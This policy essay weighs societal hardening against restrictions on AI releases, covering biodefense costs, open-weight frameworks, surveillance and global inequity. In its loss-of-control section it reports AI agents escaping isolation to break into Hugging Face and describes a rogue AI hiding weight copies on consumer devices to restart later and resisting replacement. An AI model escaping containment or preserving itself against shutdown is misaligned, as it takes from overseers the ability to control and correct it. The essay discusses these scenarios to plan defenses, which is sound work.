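The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats resilience as an additional layer that complements technical safeguards and risk management, on the assumption that no single measure is dependable enough. It also calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested", which is a good reason not to remove the other layers yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes resilience as most important where prevention is difficult, but warns that it is hard to prepare for unknown incidents. Few people would object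 to having several layers, but that doesn't settle which layer a government should give additional funding to first.

### When an attack costs less than the defense

Canadian researchers rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000 in the 2010s. The RAND plan for respirators, air filters and disease detection would cost $1.8 billion to set up, or 18,000 times as much. Hardening would be hopeless if a defender had to outspend every attacker by that ratio.

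But a defender should compare the cost of protection with the harm it prevents. The RAND plan would cost about $440 million a year over ten years, including $260 million for detection but excluding equipment upkeep. As an invented example, suppose an engineered pandemic would cost the country $10 trillion and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the plan pays for itself if it prevents 4.4% of that loss. Even if upkeep doubled the plan's cost, preventing 9% would be enough.

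Cheap attacks are a more serious problem if the attacker can respond to each new defense by buying another attack. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, proposed in 1985 that missile defenses were worth building only if adding more of them cost less than adding enough missiles to overcome them. Large blast shelters would have failed a similar test, and vaccines made for a single germ may fail it too. Respirators do better because the government doesn't have to buy a second set for a second airborne disease.

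Nitze's rule applies best to states, which can afford many attacks. Lone attackers probably lack skill and time more than money, so the rule will matter more for them if AI supplies the skill.

### Could better defenses excuse a careless release?

Hardening could make AI companies less careful. If a company believes society can absorb more attacks, it may release a more dangerous model. The added risk from that model would then offset some or all of the benefit of the defenses.

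*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. It lists four factors for deciding how dangerous an open-weight model may be: the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it, the setting in which they would use it, and "societal resilience". The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release in one society but acceptable in another.

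This is reasonable if the estimate of resilience is accurate. The respirator program in the earlier example can offset a leak that multiplies successful attacks by about 2.8, assuming that 80% of the equipment works. Suppose a developer relies on that figure and releases a model with that effect. If only 40% of the equipment works, expected harm is about 1.9 times its original level. The developer can't take back the weights, so the added risk lasts until the country repairs its respirators.

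There is no evidence that Z.ai has used the framework this way. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, and poor societal resilience would be a reason to delay a release. They report that vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 before wider access, and that its weights came out only after safety evaluations. But the framework doesn't specify how much danger is acceptable given a country's preparations. Until someone can measure readiness, as Gandhi and colleagues hope to do, it would be safer to block releases because of poor resilience than to allow them because of claims of good resilience.

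Restrictions can also encourage governments to neglect hardening. A government that has banned exports of a dangerous model may feel less pressure to replace its respirators. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a restriction eventually fails, the damage will be greater in a society that hasn't invested in resilience.

### Countries that can't afford it

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people everywhere can download them, including people who want to attack countries with few defenses. A $25 respirator costs more than twice what governments in low-income countries typically spend on a person's health in a year. In 2021, rich countries got most of the early doses of COVID-19 vaccines. By the end of the year, fewer than one in ten people in Africa were fully vaccinated, compared with roughly two-thirds of people in high-income countries.

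Uneven defenses across countries are a serious problem for any release decision based on resilience, because a developer can't publish weights only for well-defended countries such as Switzerland. If it bases its decision on a well-defended country, it exposes the others, and if it bases it on the least defended one, good defenses elsewhere will hardly affect the decision.

Restrictions can leave poor countries behind as well. Companies are more likely to give early access to a large American bank than to a small African utility, and export orders like June's can shut out foreign users. Open weights at least let a local programmer run the model and adapt it to the country's needs, if the country has suitable computers and skilled people.

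Some kinds of hardening are cheap to share. Once programmers have fixed or verified an open-source library, a hospital in Malawi can use it for free, though someone still has to install it. Rich countries could also pay for defenses abroad, as the United States did when it gave Costa Rica $25 million for cybersecurity after ransomware attacks crippled much of its government in 2022. They have a selfish reason to pay for defenses against contagious diseases, because stopping an outbreak abroad protects them too.

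### Powers that outlast the emergency

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a government trying to stop the spread of AI will need ever more control over what people build and publish. They point to American attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later officials rolled back the restrictions. Toner notes that some people concerned about AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to dangerous technology.

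Hardening can expand state power too. An outbreak detection program may collect samples from millions of people, and an emergency plan may let officials close workplaces or disconnect networks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Singapore's government said it would use data from its contact-tracing program only to trace contacts. In January 2021 it disclosed that police could also use the data in criminal investigations.

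The danger varies greatly among measures. Respirators, air filters and software patches work without recording what anyone does. Testing sewage from a whole airport reveals much less about individuals than swabbing named people. A government can reduce the danger further by deleting personal data quickly and making emergency powers expire unless the legislature renews them. So the passive defenses with the strongest case for protecting people also tend to require the least new authority, while detection and emergency response need closer supervision.

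### When the attacker is an AI system

Toner excludes from her argument the risk that people lose control of AI systems. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none with machines smarter and more capable than themselves. This concern is no longer purely theoretical, because in July 2026 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

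Some hardening works no matter who is attacking. A respirator would filter a germ designed by an AI system, and a correctly verified program would resist an AI intruder as well as a human one. But an AI system doesn't need food or clean air, and one with broad access could attack many targets at once and corrupt the software that detects outbreaks or distributes supplies.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidents from deliberate resistance. In an accident, AI systems might interact too quickly for people to intervene, as in a stock-market crash driven by automated trading. An automatic circuit breaker could disconnect the systems, and people could reset it after fixing the cause. If an AI system is deliberately evading control, people would need to escalate step by step, from isolating one machine to shutting down networks or even power supplies.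 They couldn't simply reconnect everything afterwards, because the system might have hidden copies of its weights on consumer devices, with a program that restarts it when the news reports that restrictions have ended.

One of the two tasks Gruetzemacher gives hardening is to make sure people can still regain control. For example, autonomous robots might stop working unless they regularly receive cryptographic authorization from people, and power plants might keep physical shutdown controls that nobody can override through a network. The aim is to rely on physical and mathematical limits, so people don't have to outsmart the AI system.

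The other task is to help society survive the shutdown. Suppose officials think there is a chance *p* that an alarm is real. A shutdown would cost *S*, and an uncontrolled system would cause a loss of *L* that the shutdown could prevent. A shutdown is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *S*

If *L* is $1 trillion and *S* is $100 billion, officials should act only if they think the chance is above 10%. If stored food, backup power and manual procedures cut *S* to $20 billion, the threshold falls to 2%. Officials could then act earlier, while the system was less entrenched. They would also have more false alarms, so the plan would need clear rules about who could order a shutdown and how it would end.

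Gruetzemacher also hopes that good preparation would deter an AI system from trying to take control. This is even harder to assess than the deterrence of human attackers, and he notes that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon might take large risks anyway. He is more persuasive about food and backup power, which would be useful in many other disasters. The cryptographic and physical controls depend on people finding every important way an AI system could take control, and the system might need only one that they missed. One country's precautions could also fail if the system had copies in other countries.

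Krueger (2026) argues in *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. If so, hardening against uncontrolled AI can only supplement careful training, testing and containment. Some measures that help against human attackers could worsen the danger from uncontrolled AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models, competition and widely available AI for defense might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would cautiously pursue these policies and be ready to change course. But a government that changed course couldn't recall open model weights that had already been released.

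### Testing restrictions by the same standards

Critics of hardening can point to supplies that went bad, such as rancid biscuits and expired masks. Restrictions deserve the same scrutiny of what they cost, how quickly they lose effectiveness and whom they cover.

Restrictions cause developers to lose sales and legitimate users to lose access, and many of these losses fall outside the government's budget. Puri shows why tighter limits on computing would make such losses large. He simulated the computing needed for campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and fake images. Ten older data-center chips, which cost a few thousand dollars in total on eBay, could have run any of them. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems needed more computing, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would have stopped this work too. The result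 doesn't apply to controls on the much larger clusters that train leading models.

Restrictions can stop working sooner than shelter supplies expire. Tse and colleagues report that training on as few as ten unrelated examples has restored dangerous knowledge that a model had been made to "unlearn." Leaving hazardous material out of the original training data works much better, because users can't reactivate knowledge the model never had. But they can still supply the missing information in a prompt, and the precaution applies only to models whose developers take it.

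Incomplete coverage also affects restrictions and hardening differently. A patch installed on nine-tenths of servers still protects those servers, but if nine out of ten developers withhold a capability and the tenth publishes it, attackers everywhere can get it. If each of ten developers able to build a dangerous model independently had a 10% chance of publishing its weights within a year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 65%.

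| Developers able to build the model | Chance that nobody publishes it within a year |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

The 10% is invented, and real developers influence one another. But the table shows why a restriction that works when two companies have a capability may fail soon after costs fall and 20 companies have it. A government can try to lower each developer's chance of publishing, perhaps through an international agreement, but nearly everyone would have to comply.

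### Competing and helping

Restrictions and hardening don't compete much for public money, because an export order costs the Treasury little, while respirators need an appropriation. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that restrictions have a political advantage. The president can often impose them without Congress, and they burden the companies that many people blame for the danger. Hardening needs a different political argument. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) suggests that a country's gain from AI depends on how much benefit is left after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. That argument might appeal to officials who want faster AI development and would resist restrictions.

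Restriction and hardening conflict most over access to the models. An agency trying to stop a leak wants few people to have a powerful cyber model, but defenders want it widely shared, which is why Saxe favors wide access. Giving it first to people who maintain widely used software is a good compromise, because each of them can protect many others. Early access helps less in biology, where a vaccine developer may need years to turn it into protection.

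Good defenses can also make milder restrictions sufficient. If hospitals take a year to install an important fix, a government that wants to protect them has to hold a model back for a year, and may need intrusive controls on other developers to do it. If hospitals take a month, a short staged release might be enough. Tests that companies run before release can in turn show defenders which weaknesses to fix first.

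For ordinary misuse, governments should fund hardening first, because equipment and repairs take longer to deliver than restrictions take to impose. They should order general protections now and save short, targeted delays for capabilities that defenders aren't ready for. For an AI system that might escape control, containment has to come first, because nobody knows whether the available defenses would work against it.
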